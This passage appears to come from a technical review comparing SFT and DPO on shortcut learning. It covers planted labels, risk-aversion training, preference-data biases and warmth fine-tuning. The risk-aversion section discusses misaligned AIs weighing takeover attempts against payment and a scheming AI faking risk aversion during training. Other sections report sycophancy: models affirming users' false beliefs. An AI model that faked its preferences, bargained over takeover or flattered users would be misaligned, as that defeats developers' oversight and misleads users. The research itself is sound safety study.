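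The SFT experiments by Jia and Wu also cast doubt on using 10% flawed data as the mild condition. Jia and Wu mixed labelled questions into otherwise unlabelled training data and measured accuracy when the label marked a wrong option. When trained without any labels, Qwen3 scored 66.8% on this test and Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 81.5%. With labels on about 1% of the data, only 61 examples, accuracy was 49.6% for Qwen3 and 47.8% for Gemma. With labels on 10%, it was 10.4% and 8.0%.

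Accuracy without labels stayed above 81% in all of these mixtures, so a test without labels would have missed the drop almost completely. Comparing only the 10% and 90% mixtures would also have missed most of it. This could explain the keyword results in the earlier study. If SFT had already taught the model to favour the keyword from 10% of the data, adding more would have changed little. The size of the first drop is uncertain because each mixture used one seed and the models trained without labels were tested on a larger set of questions. The drop between the 1% and 10% mixtures is too large for these limitations to matter much.

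A shortcut's *reliability* is how often it points to the right answer when it is present, which is separate from the share of examples that contain it. The label was always right in the mixtures, but Jia and Wu varied its reliability in separate SFT runs by sometimes putting the high-reward label on a wrong option while still training on the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misleading label 5.3% of the time when the label had been right in half of the training items, and 94.6% of the time when it had always been right.

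The paper suggests that a model may favour the label because following it is a simpler rule than answering the question, but it did not measure simplicity. Another possibility is that the model relies on whichever source is more accurate. If a label is right 95% of the time and the model's own answer is right 85% of the time, the label is more likely to be right when they disagree. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, models trained with a label that was right half the time got 81–87% of questions right without it. The models' tendency to follow the label rose most steeply when the label was right about 86–94% of the time, not far above their own accuracy. In the runs where the label was right 90% of the time, Gemma was the most accurate of the three models without a label. It also needed the most reliable label before it switched to following it.

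This would fit the theory for DPO in the previous section, where a shortcut gets weight when it predicts the right answer better than the core features the model can measure. It also means that a counterexample is more useful than another clean item, because a question with the label on a wrong option gives evidence against following labels, while an unlabelled question gives none. The date dataset has no such counterexamples.

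Learning the shortcut sometimes weakened the models' original ability. After training with a perfectly reliable label, the models still answered 72–78% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly on average when the label was missing. On GSM8K, accuracy without the label fell to 32–41%. Jia and Wu cannot say why the two differ, because the training settings and prompts also differed. Even on CommonsenseQA, Gemma's accuracy dropped to 37% when every option carried the high reward and the label no longer distinguished between them. Qwen3 and Llama kept 80% and 74% accuracy in that test.

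One control raises the possibility that SFT can remove a shortcut of this kind. A Qwen3 model trained only on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses without reward labels, still followed a misleading label in 59.7% of its answers. After SFT on unlabelled CommonsenseQA questions, the figure was 16.4%. Jia and Wu suggest that Qwen3 may already have tended to trust such labels, and that practice at answering the questions suppressed the tendency. But they did not test the untuned model's written answers, so Alpaca training could also have created the habit.

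### Comparisons without a planted shortcut

A weak score after one epoch need not be DPO's limit. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), models trained for up to ten epochs to recognise paraphrases reached 89.46% accuracy with DPO alone and 89.87% with SFT alone. This task was easy for DPO, though, because the preference pairs contained nearly the same information as the labels. On choices about risk, by contrast, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that DPO stayed near the base model on most test sets.

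DPO can also fail by changing the model in an unhelpful direction, rather than by changing it too little. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in computer code, using pairs of correct completions and wrong ones designed to look plausible. SFT on the correct completions worked well, but DPO on the pairs collapsed. The paper attributes this to DPO rewarding any move away from the rejected completion, even if the model then writes past the end of the gap. These data had no planted shortcut, so a low DPO score on a flawed dataset is not in itself evidence of shortcut learning.

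SFT may also learn superficial features from good examples. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) compared the methods on questions about European financial regulation, using pairs in which the rejected answer had been corrupted. SFT's answers averaged 300 words and 5.1 citations, compared with 237 words and 1.6 citations for DPO's. SFT also did better with the judges, winning on 68% of questions compared with 49% for DPO. But it scored only 0.181 for citing the right sources, lower than both the untuned model and DPO (0.229), and many of its extra citations were invented.

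SFT had learned to produce answers that looked well supported. The log-linear model predicts this for a habit that chosen and rejected answers share. If the corrupted answers kept most of their citations, DPO would have done little to add more, whereas SFT raised the number of citations towards that in its training examples. A judge who likes citations would then see the shortcut as an improvement.

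A similar difference may explain a result with models that handle both images and text. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) gave SFT and DPO equal amounts of data in one answer format, then tested them in that format and a new one. SFT learned the training format fastest, but DPO did better in the new one. The gap on the paper's measure of generalisation widened with further training, whereas we'd expect it to narrow if DPO had merely been slow to start. DPO with an SFT term added to its loss generalised best, so learning from the chosen responses was not harmful in itself.

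*Correlation or Causation* (2025) tried to separate spurious from genuine influences directly in Mistral-7B, testing the base model, the model after SFT, and then after DPO. It estimated how much the final answer depended on the model's written reasoning and how much it depended on the instruction independently of that reasoning. SFT increased the answer's direct dependence on the instruction and reduced its dependence on the reasoning. DPO then reduced both.

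The paper treats the direct link as spurious, so it describes DPO as suppressing a spurious pattern while somewhat weakening a genuine one. This is debatable, because the instruction contains the question, and relying on it directly makes sense if the model has already learned the answer. The comparison also can't show what DPO would have done in place of SFT, because DPO started from the SFT model.

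## Does training on risk-averse choices teach risk aversion or a shortcut?

Training on small gambles can make a language model choose cautiously when the stakes are enormous, but the model may not have learned risk aversion, because several simpler rules lead to the same choices at high stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this kind of training, RiskAverseOOD ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data). RiskAverseOOD is meant to teach a value, so no fact about the world makes the cautious option right, whereas in the date dataset a passage determines which answer is correct.

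### One gamble in numbers

Suppose an agent can have $40 for sure or flip a coin for $100 or nothing. The flip is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. A risk-averse agent gets less from each extra dollar, so it may prefer the $40. Zhang and colleagues aim for a particular form, *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), in which the utility of gaining x dollars is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

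The sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. It would take the flip over any sure amount below about $38. It would also take a 75% chance of $600 (0.748) over a sure $5 (0.049), so the target is a degree of caution rather than a refusal to gamble.

The target comes from a safety proposal, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues that developers could pay misaligned AIs to cooperate if the AIs are risk-averse about resources. Suppose an AI thinks a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success, and there is a 51% chance that humans will honour their offer to pay it for cooperating. A risk-neutral AI would demand about 98% of what it could seize. An AI with the utility function above would accept $394, because $394 has a utility of 0.98 and even the whole universe has a utility of at most 1.

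Developers can't safely or cheaply offer an AI real fortunes during training, and future AIs may recognise fake ones. RiskAverseOOD therefore allows training only on prizes of up to $100. It tests the model on larger prizes, including astronomical ones, and the whole range covers 98 orders of magnitude. All the prizes are imaginary, so the study measures how a model's choices in hypothetical questions generalise. The model may choose differently with real resources.

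### Which simpler rules fit the choices?

Each question asks the model to imagine being an artificial agent and choose from a list of gambles. The *Cooperate* option has the highest expected utility for the target agent. In the higher-stakes tests, the alternative is *Rebel*, which has a higher expected value but usually a lower chance of success.

At least three simpler rules also choose the sure $40 over the coin flip:

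- take the option most likely to pay
- take the option with the smaller top prize
- take the option with the lower expected value

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, a follow-up study, reprints a medium-stakes question in which all three also choose Cooperate. Cooperate offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. Rebel offers a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000.

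At such stakes, gains of $28,000 and $890,000 both have a utility of almost exactly 1, and the possible loss outweighs either of them. Only the probability of the loss matters, so the target preference is for the option with a 14% chance of loss over the one with a 22% chance. Raising the stakes therefore makes risk aversion harder to distinguish from a preference for the safest-looking option. Transfer to high stakes is good evidence against rules tied to particular amounts, such as "refuse any prize above $60", but it can't rule out the three rules above.

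A different kind of rule is to apply the utility formula 1 − e^(−0.01x) whenever a question lists gambles. A model that followed it would choose correctly between those gambles at any stakes, but might show no caution in other decisions. The SFT data could easily teach this rule, because each example answer works through the utility calculation before choosing.

### Testing for too much caution

Too much risk aversion can also make an AI unsafe. In Forethought's example, an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The target agent cooperates, but an agent ten times as risk-averse steals. An agent following any of the three simple rules would also steal, because stealing has the higher chance of success, the smaller prize and the lower expected value.

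RiskAverseOOD has 1,000 questions with such *steal* options. They are useful for testing whether a model follows the simple rules, though some mistakes are ambiguous. In the first question, for example, the steal option also has the higher expected value ($1,670 against $614), so a risk-neutral model would choose it too.

In the follow-up study, one Gemma-4-31B model was trained to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt described a risk-averse character. The trained model chose Cooperate in 96.5% of astronomical-stakes questions and made the risk-averse choice every time in three new question formats. But in a separate test of 64 gambles that the target agent would accept, it turned down every one. Even so, it scored 61.5% on the steal questions, compared with 82.0% before training, so a model can get a middling score there and still be much too cautious.

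### How the training differed

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* also reran the SFT, tie-training and DPO recipes with the data and settings that Zhang and colleagues released. SFT used 1,000 worked answers for four epochs. Tie training was SFT with 300 of those questions replaced by ones where two or three options tied exactly for best. DPO used 600 pairs for three epochs, with β = 0.1. All three used 16 examples or pairs per update, so SFT and tie training each made about 250 updates and DPO made about 113.

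Zhang and colleagues also tried *activation steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged.

In each DPO pair, the chosen answer used the target utility function and the rejected answer used risk-neutral reasoning. None of the rejected answers was too cautious. When a question has only two options and the two answers recommend different ones, the rule "take the option with the lower expected value" always selects the option that the chosen answer recommends.

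The SFT data may contain more evidence against that rule. One GPU-hours question, adapted from a low-stakes money question, asks the model to choose between a near-certain loss of 12 hours and a gamble with an 84% chance of gaining 75 hours and a 16% chance of losing 84. The gamble has the larger possible loss, but both the target agent and a risk-neutral one would choose it. A worked answer to such a question teaches the model to accept a good gamble. In a DPO pair, both answers would recommend the gamble, so the choice itself would teach the model nothing.

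### The results for Qwen3-8B

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-8B. An earlier workshop abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gave somewhat different figures. The table shows the percentage of the time the model chose Cooperate at astronomical stakes.

| | Earlier abstract | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.45 | 2 |
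| SFT | 65 | 70 |
| Tie training | 67 | 70 |
| DPO | 46 | 52 |
| Activation steering | "performing poorly" | 39 |

Neither abstract explains the changes. DPO trails SFT by 18 or 19 points in both versions. Tie training's two-point lead over SFT disappeared in the revision, but it was too small to mean much.

The rise from 2% is large, and it is unlikely to reflect a tendency that the model already had. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that an untrained Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral on gambles worth anywhere from $10 to $10 million. The same test would need a more careful baseline on stronger models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had risk premiums of about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million, so they become more cautious as stakes rise without any special training. (A risk premium is the share of a gamble's expected value that an agent would give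 up for certainty.)

After SFT or tie training, Qwen3-8B still chose Rebel about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion does not yet generalise "consistently enough to serve as a reliable failsafe". These failures are also evidence that the model was not always following one of the simple rules, since any of them would have led it to choose Cooperate nearly every time. Some of the failures may be arithmetic errors, because calculating the utility of an enormous loss involves numbers like e^700.

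Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs (100% in the earlier abstract). The excessively cautious examples matter because a reward model that simply gave higher scores to more caution would rank them above the risk-averse ones.

But recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it. The text of an answer may also reveal whether the answer is right. If each answer states its utility formula, the reward model could score answers by whether they state the right formula and ignore the gamble. A stricter test would use answers that all state the right formula but sometimes make the wrong choice.

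### Does SFT really teach more risk aversion than DPO?

SFT on Qwen3-8B used more examples, more epochs and more than twice as many updates compared with DPO, so the gap between their results can't show that the SFT objective is better at teaching risk aversion.

The ranking also changed when *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used the recipes on four newer models. The table again shows the percentage of Cooperate choices at astronomical stakes.

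| | Before training | SFT | Tie training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5 | 68.5 | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 33.5 | 86.5 | 3.5 |

DPO had almost no effect on three models and was clearly the best method on the fourth. Each figure comes from one training run and at most 200 questions, so small differences mean little, but many of these differences are large. The models were tested with thinking mode off, even though the Qwen models were trained on examples that put the calculation in the thinking channel. This may have held back SFT and tie training on those models.

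*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found the opposite ranking to Zhang and colleagues. DPO was consistently more effective than SFT at moving models towards a chosen attitude to risk. Its advantage was greatest for more structured targets, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses.

The steal questions better show what each method taught. After SFT, three of the four newer models scored about 96% on them, up from 60–82%. SFT made the same three models much more cautious at astronomical stakes. A model that had learned to take the most likely payment would become more cautious at high stakes but do worse on typical steal questions. SFT therefore seems to have taught these models roughly the right degree of caution, at least for lists of gambles with stakes not far above those in training.

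DPO's one clear success is less convincing. On Qwen3.8-27B, DPO raised the Cooperate rate at astronomical stakes by 33 points but lowered the score on the steal questions from 68.0% to 57.5%. We'd expect this if DPO had taught the model to prefer safer-looking options in general. However, the same model accepted 92% of the 64 favourable gambles in the separate test, so it was far from refusing every risk.

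### Does the caution extend beyond lists of gambles?

A model that has learned to value resources in a risk-averse way should be cautious however a decision is presented. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested this by placing the decision inside a longer task, having the model act through a software tool, describing probabilities in words, or asking the model to divide a budget between a gamble and a safe alternative.

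Transfer to these formats ranged from none to a great deal. After SFT, Gemma-4-12B made the target agent's choice in 85.0% of cases on average, up from 47.2% before. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 54.8% of cases, against 55.3% before, even though SFT had raised its Cooperate rate at astronomical stakes by 28 points.

Results on the budget questions suggest that the caution depends on doing the calculation. After SFT, the two Qwen models typically answered in nine tokens, too few to work anything out. The share of their answers closest to the risk-neutral choice, staking the whole budget, rose from 86% and 80% before training to 98% and 94% after. Gemma-4-12B typically wrote more than 700 tokens after SFT, and the share of its answers closest to the target agent's choice rose from 19% to 52%. Because this comparison is between different models, it can't show that the calculation caused the caution,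 but it's what we'd expect if SFT had taught a procedure that only some question formats trigger.

A model can score well on the budget test by using a shortcut. After DPO, 73% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were closest to the target agent's choice, but its median answer was to stake 50%, and it typically used only five tokens. The target agent's median stake was 13%, and 50% is closer to that than to the risk-neutral 100%. A model that always staked half would therefore often be scored as having the right degree of caution.

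Other evidence suggests that SFT taught a habit of calculating. After SFT or tie training, the Gemma models often responded to unrelated multiple-choice questions, such as ones about seeking power, with a worked calculation and reached the length limit before naming an option. The log-linear model predicts this for SFT, but much less of it for DPO if the rejected answers also contain calculations.

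SFT also did not clearly make the models describe themselves as more risk-averse. In one test, the models answered whether they would say various statements about risk. Gemma-4-12B gave the answer that fits a risk-averse character 51.0% of the time before SFT and 66.6% after. But on a matching test for a risk-neutral character, its share of fitting answers rose more, from 52.7% to 74.1%.

Cautious choices alone don't show what produced them. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluated 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected payoff, though people usually offer little to play it. They warn that a cautious-looking answer need not come from the way people make such decisions.

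### Caution with other people's resources

Zhang and colleagues found that the learned caution partly carried over from the agent's own money to computing time, lives saved and money belonging to a user. This is evidence that training did not teach a rule that applies only to dollars. It is less clearly evidence that training taught the intended value, because the safety proposal concerns what an AI wants for itself, and an AI that invests a user's money should follow the user's attitude to risk.

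By that standard, some of the transfer looks like a mistake. In the follow-up study, tie training raised Gemma-4-31B's rate of risk-averse choices with a user's money from 21.3% to 80.7%. This counts as success on the benchmark, but not for a user who wants the highest expected return. A test of the intended value would have to state what the user wants and measure whether the model follows it while staying cautious with its own resources.

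### How much would a shortcut matter?

Critics of the safety proposal object that a scheming AI could fake risk aversion during training, choosing cautiously in small gambles so that training doesn't change its real preferences. Forethought claims only that the approach has a good enough chance of success to be worth pursuing, mainly because risk aversion is a broad target and developers can reward it accurately. Accurate rewards don't answer the objection, since an AI that fakes risk aversion earns the same rewards as one that is risk-averse. The breadth of the target is a better reply to the worry that training teaches a shortcut.

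According to Forethought, an AI's preferences could be messy and depend on context, as long as it generally prefers a likely modest payment to a less likely takeover. An AI that always took the most likely payment would meet this condition. It would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, just as the target agent does. Its main additional fault would be stealing small sums when it expected to get away with it.

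A more serious failure would be learning to calculate only when a question lists the gambles. A real opportunity to seize resources is unlikely to come with the probabilities written out, so an AI that had learned this could choose correctly throughout the benchmark and still act on the opportunity without any caution.

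## Which shortcuts do models learn from ordinary preference data?

Ordinary preference data often favour longer responses and responses with lists, and language model judges tend to favour agreement with the user. A model trained on the data can learn these patterns even though nobody planted them. Developers can also create a shortcut by using one model to write all the chosen responses and another to write all the rejected ones, because any consistent difference between the two models' responses then predicts the label. SFT can teach unwanted behaviour even without preference labels. Fine-tuning models on warmer conversation alone made them affirm users' false beliefs more often.

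### Length, lists and agreement

Researchers had identified all three patterns by 2024. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work that found wordier responses after both RLHF and DPO.

In newer data, the bias towards longer responses can be small. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured it in the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many models wrote the responses, and a language model judged which were better. The chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, and the median difference was 64 characters. Always picking the longer response would therefore do little better than guessing. Long DPO training at a low β could still amplify the bias.

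The bias towards lists is stronger. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection that many open reward models use for training. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Reward models trained on this collection relied on such features more than people did. On edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred, averaged across five features, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. These were reward models rather than DPO models, but DPO fits the same kind of labels with the same kind of loss.

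Automated judges seem to favour agreement with the user more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between a neutral response and a more agreeable version. The models chose the agreeable one in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models favoured agreement no more than people did. A dataset labelled by commercial models like these would probably teach more agreement than one labelled by people, although newer judges may behave differently.

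### The delta learning hypothesis

Developers can avoid the cost of judges by having a larger and a smaller model answer each prompt and treating the larger model's answer as the chosen one. This might work because, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

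One experiment trained Llama 3 models on a popular preference dataset after removing every response by a model about as strong as Llama 3. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO, but fell to 56.1 with SFT on the chosen responses. SFT made the model imitate weaker models, whereas DPO pushed it toward what distinguishes better responses from worse ones. In a larger test, training on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters worked about as well as training on a leading open dataset, whose responses came from much stronger models and were judged by GPT-4o.

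Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on the number of bold section headings in a response. The table shows the average for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after each kind of training.

| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
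| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs with three sections against two, the language model turned almost every word into a heading. The log-linear model predicts all three DPO results, including the lack of change when both responses have three sections. It does not predict that SFT on responses with nine sections would produce almost 25 sections. Perhaps each heading makes another more likely.

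This experiment supports Geng and colleagues' hypothesis, but it also points to a risk, because DPO extrapolates a difference in formatting as readily as a difference in quality. If the larger model in a pair uses slightly more headings, DPO can teach the trained model to use far more.

### When one model writes every chosen response

Curci and colleagues tested how well the method works with other models. They kept the prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data but replaced the responses with new ones from two models of the same family, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. They made five such datasets, trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on each, and compared the results with those from DPO on the original judged data.

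The last column of the table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, across the four trained models and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, science, instruction-following, mathematics and coding.

| Who wrote the responses | Chosen response longer | Median extra characters in chosen | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | 2.5 |
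| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | 1.0 |

Every single-pair dataset produced a smaller average gain than the judged data, but there were exceptions among individual models. Mistral-7B, for example, gained 0.5 points from the judged data and 0.8 from the Gemma pair. The difference was larger for the OLMo 2 model that the dataset was originally designed for, which gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost an average of 0.1 points from the single pairs.

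Length cannot be the whole explanation. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the chosen responses were no longer than the rejected ones, but these pairs still fell well short of the judged data. The researchers also used a version of DPO that divides each response's change in log-probability by its number of tokens, which reduces the effect of length.

Formatting still distinguished chosen from rejected answers when their lengths were nearly equal. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K arithmetic problems using only eleven formatting features, such as boxed answers, bold text, numbered lists and the number of mathematical symbols. For an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length difference, the classifier scored a randomly picked chosen answer higher than a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, which they selected as an extreme case,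 it did so 100% of the time.

Some of these features may be more than style. Curci and colleagues argue that a marker required by the task would appear in both models' answers, so it could not distinguish them. This assumes that both models follow instructions equally well. If only the larger model reliably puts its final answer where the prompt asks for it, the marker distinguishes that model's answers and is also part of what makes them better.

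The paper's theory shows how a difference in habits becomes a shortcut. If a feature appears in a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones, a rule that uses only that feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models won't change this. The two models can also show a habit equally often overall but differ within each subject. If the larger model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in coding, the model in training can learn both patterns, because it can tell the subjects apart.

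The formula applies to any preference dataset, including judged ones. Single-pair data are unusual because the label records which model wrote a response. When the smaller model writes the better answer, the label is wrong, but the larger model's style still predicts it. Style therefore helps to predict the label even after accounting for every core feature, which is exactly when DPO gives a shortcut weight. When responses come from many models, the same habit sometimes appears in chosen responses and sometimes in rejected ones. But a habit that stronger models generally share, such as writing longer responses, would remain a shortcut however many models were used.

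It is less clear whether the trained models learned these styles. Their accuracy at ranking the training pairs was about 27% higher with single pairs than with judged data, but their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the models exploiting style. However, a 32-billion-parameter model's answers may also be easy to tell from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's because they are much better. The researchers did not edit the formatting in the training pairs or report how often the trained models used it, so the evidence linking style to the smaller benchmark gains is indirect.

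They also tested a mix of responses from nine models, without using a judge. If the style of a single writer was the problem, more writers should help. The average gain over the four trained models rose from 0.4 points for single pairs to 1.0 for the mix, and three of the four improved. This is fairly weak support, since the best single pair also averaged 1.0, and changing the writers also changed the quality of the responses.

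The results limit the delta learning hypothesis without refuting it. Curci and colleagues did not repeat the Qwen 2.5 experiment that worked for Geng and colleagues, and the hypothesis does not imply that every pair of models will work. They also note that the Olmo 3 developers combined single-pair and judged data and found that the two provided complementary signals.

### Predicting preferences without reading the responses

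Which model wrote a response can be a shortcut even when people choose the winners. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited EmoPrefer, a dataset of human choices between two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. The descriptions in each pair came from two different models out of seven. The audit covered 1,625 pairs, excluding those that annotators had labelled equally good.

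The simplest rule in the audit picks the description from the model with the higher win rate in a separate part of the data. The human label agreed with this rule on about two thirds of pairs and contradicted it on 552. The table shows how several predictors did on all pairs and on those 552. The score is a weighted average similar to accuracy, and guessing would score about 50.

| Information the predictor uses | All pairs | Pairs that break the pattern |
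|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Writer only | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Length and writer | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Text of both descriptions | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Text, video and audio | 66.8 | 27.5 |

The last two rows are 7-billion-parameter models trained as judges. On the full data, a predictor without access to the text of either description did about as well as these judges. The judges' input did not include the writer's identity, but they could easily have inferred it from the text, since a classifier that counted words identified the writer 99.5% of the time.

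The sharp drop in the writer-only row is almost guaranteed, because the 552 pairs are the ones where judging by the writer gives the wrong answer. The trained judges' results are more informative, because these judges could have used the text or the video to recognise the exceptions, yet they gave the same answer as the win-rate rule on 63–80% of these pairs.

Even that figure overstates the problem somewhat. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the pairs that break the rule probably contain more than their share of labelling errors. Suppose the model with the higher win rate wrote the better description 75% of the time, and annotators mislabelled 20% of pairs. The labels would then follow the rule on 65% of pairs, close to the observed share. A judge that always recognised the better description would still follow the rule on 43% of the exceptions. The trained judges followed it on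 a much larger share of the exceptions, so labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain their results.

Better evidence comes from comparing judges with and without the video. On pairs of similar length, a judge that read only the text scored 65.6, and one that also had video and audio scored 65.3. The second judge had apparently not learned to check the descriptions against the clip, which was the purpose of the task.

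Yang and colleagues also trained a judge whose score could not correlate with length or with the writer's win rate, and it performed near chance. They acknowledge that this constraint may have removed real quality along with style, because some of the seven models may describe emotions better. They did not train any model with DPO on these preferences, but their audit shows that the data contain a shortcut for predicting the winner, which DPO could also learn.

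### Fine-tuning on warmer conversation

SFT examples can also teach more than developers intended. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) fine-tuned five models for two epochs on 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o had first rewritten each of the 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. Four of the fine-tuned models were open models with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o itself.

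The test tasks covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Before training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The warm models had higher error rates on every task, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than most of these averages.

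Only about 4 points of the 11-point increase are specific to agreeing with users' false beliefs. The warm models also made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief, which is a more general loss of accuracy.

The study has unusually good controls. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic stayed about the same, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. Using a system prompt to ask untuned models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

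The shortcut here may come from what the models learned earlier rather than from the fine-tuning data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warmth often goes with not contradicting others. A model that represents the two together can't easily become warmer without becoming more agreeable. In the log-linear model, this is like having a single feature for both, so SFT raises agreement even if no example endorses a false claim.

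It is hard to be sure that the rewrites never changed a message's substance. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the rewriting instructions, which include validating the user's feelings. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch frequent changes of substance but could miss rare ones. The published version points out that cold and warm rewrites may also differ in ways other than warmth.

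Warmth may also affect safety. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth fine-tuning makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both results could be right if a model can refuse a direct request but comply with a more manipulative one.

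SFT can increase or reduce agreement, depending on the examples. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), SFT on examples built to reduce sycophancy did so significantly. The warmth study had no DPO condition, so it can't show whether training on preference pairs would have caused less harm.

### Who decides what counts as a shortcut?

Length and warmth are shortcuts only if people don't want them for their own sake, which is often debatable. A longer answer may be more thorough, and someone in distress may need a warm reply more than a complete one.

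Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about a response's true quality once we know the prompt and all the response's other listed features. Length is therefore not spurious if it conveys thoroughness that no other listed feature captures, but adding a good measure of thoroughness to the list could make it spurious. A preference dataset doesn't record true quality, so the data alone cannot settle which features are shortcuts. The same choices could come from annotators who value thoroughness or from annotators who are simply impressed by long answers.

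Edited pairs can help show whether people like a feature itself or something that accompanies it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when two responses differed mainly in one feature, people's preference for lists was stronger than in the ordinary training data, while their preference for jargon was weaker. This suggests that people like lists themselves, but prefer responses with jargon in ordinary data partly because jargon accompanies something else they like. Still, a preference for lists could be a mistake if lists make a weak argument look organised. Measuring annotators' preferences can't settle whether to follow them in such cases, because that is a decision about what the intended preference should be.

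Penalising a suspected shortcut can make a model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and penalised long responses. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers. Without the penalty, accuracy stayed at its original level, so the penalty caused the drop. They conclude that training had replaced one bias with another, overconfidence. Some of the lost text may also have helped the model answer correctly, in which case length was partly a core feature.

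Features can also correlate in unexpected ways. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people who described a conflict in which other readers blamed them. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A preference for brevity might therefore increase sycophancy, although the length penalty in their experiment did not measurably do so.

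Warmth is easier to deal with, because developers can want it without wanting the errors that came with it. A model can comfort a sad user and still tell them that the Earth is round. In the warmth study, developers would want responses that are both warm and correct, so the fault is affirming false beliefs rather than the warm tone. Testing for this fault requires comparing a warm correct answer with a warm incorrect one, because a measure of warmth alone would score them the same.

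## Can training on equally good responses weaken a shortcut?

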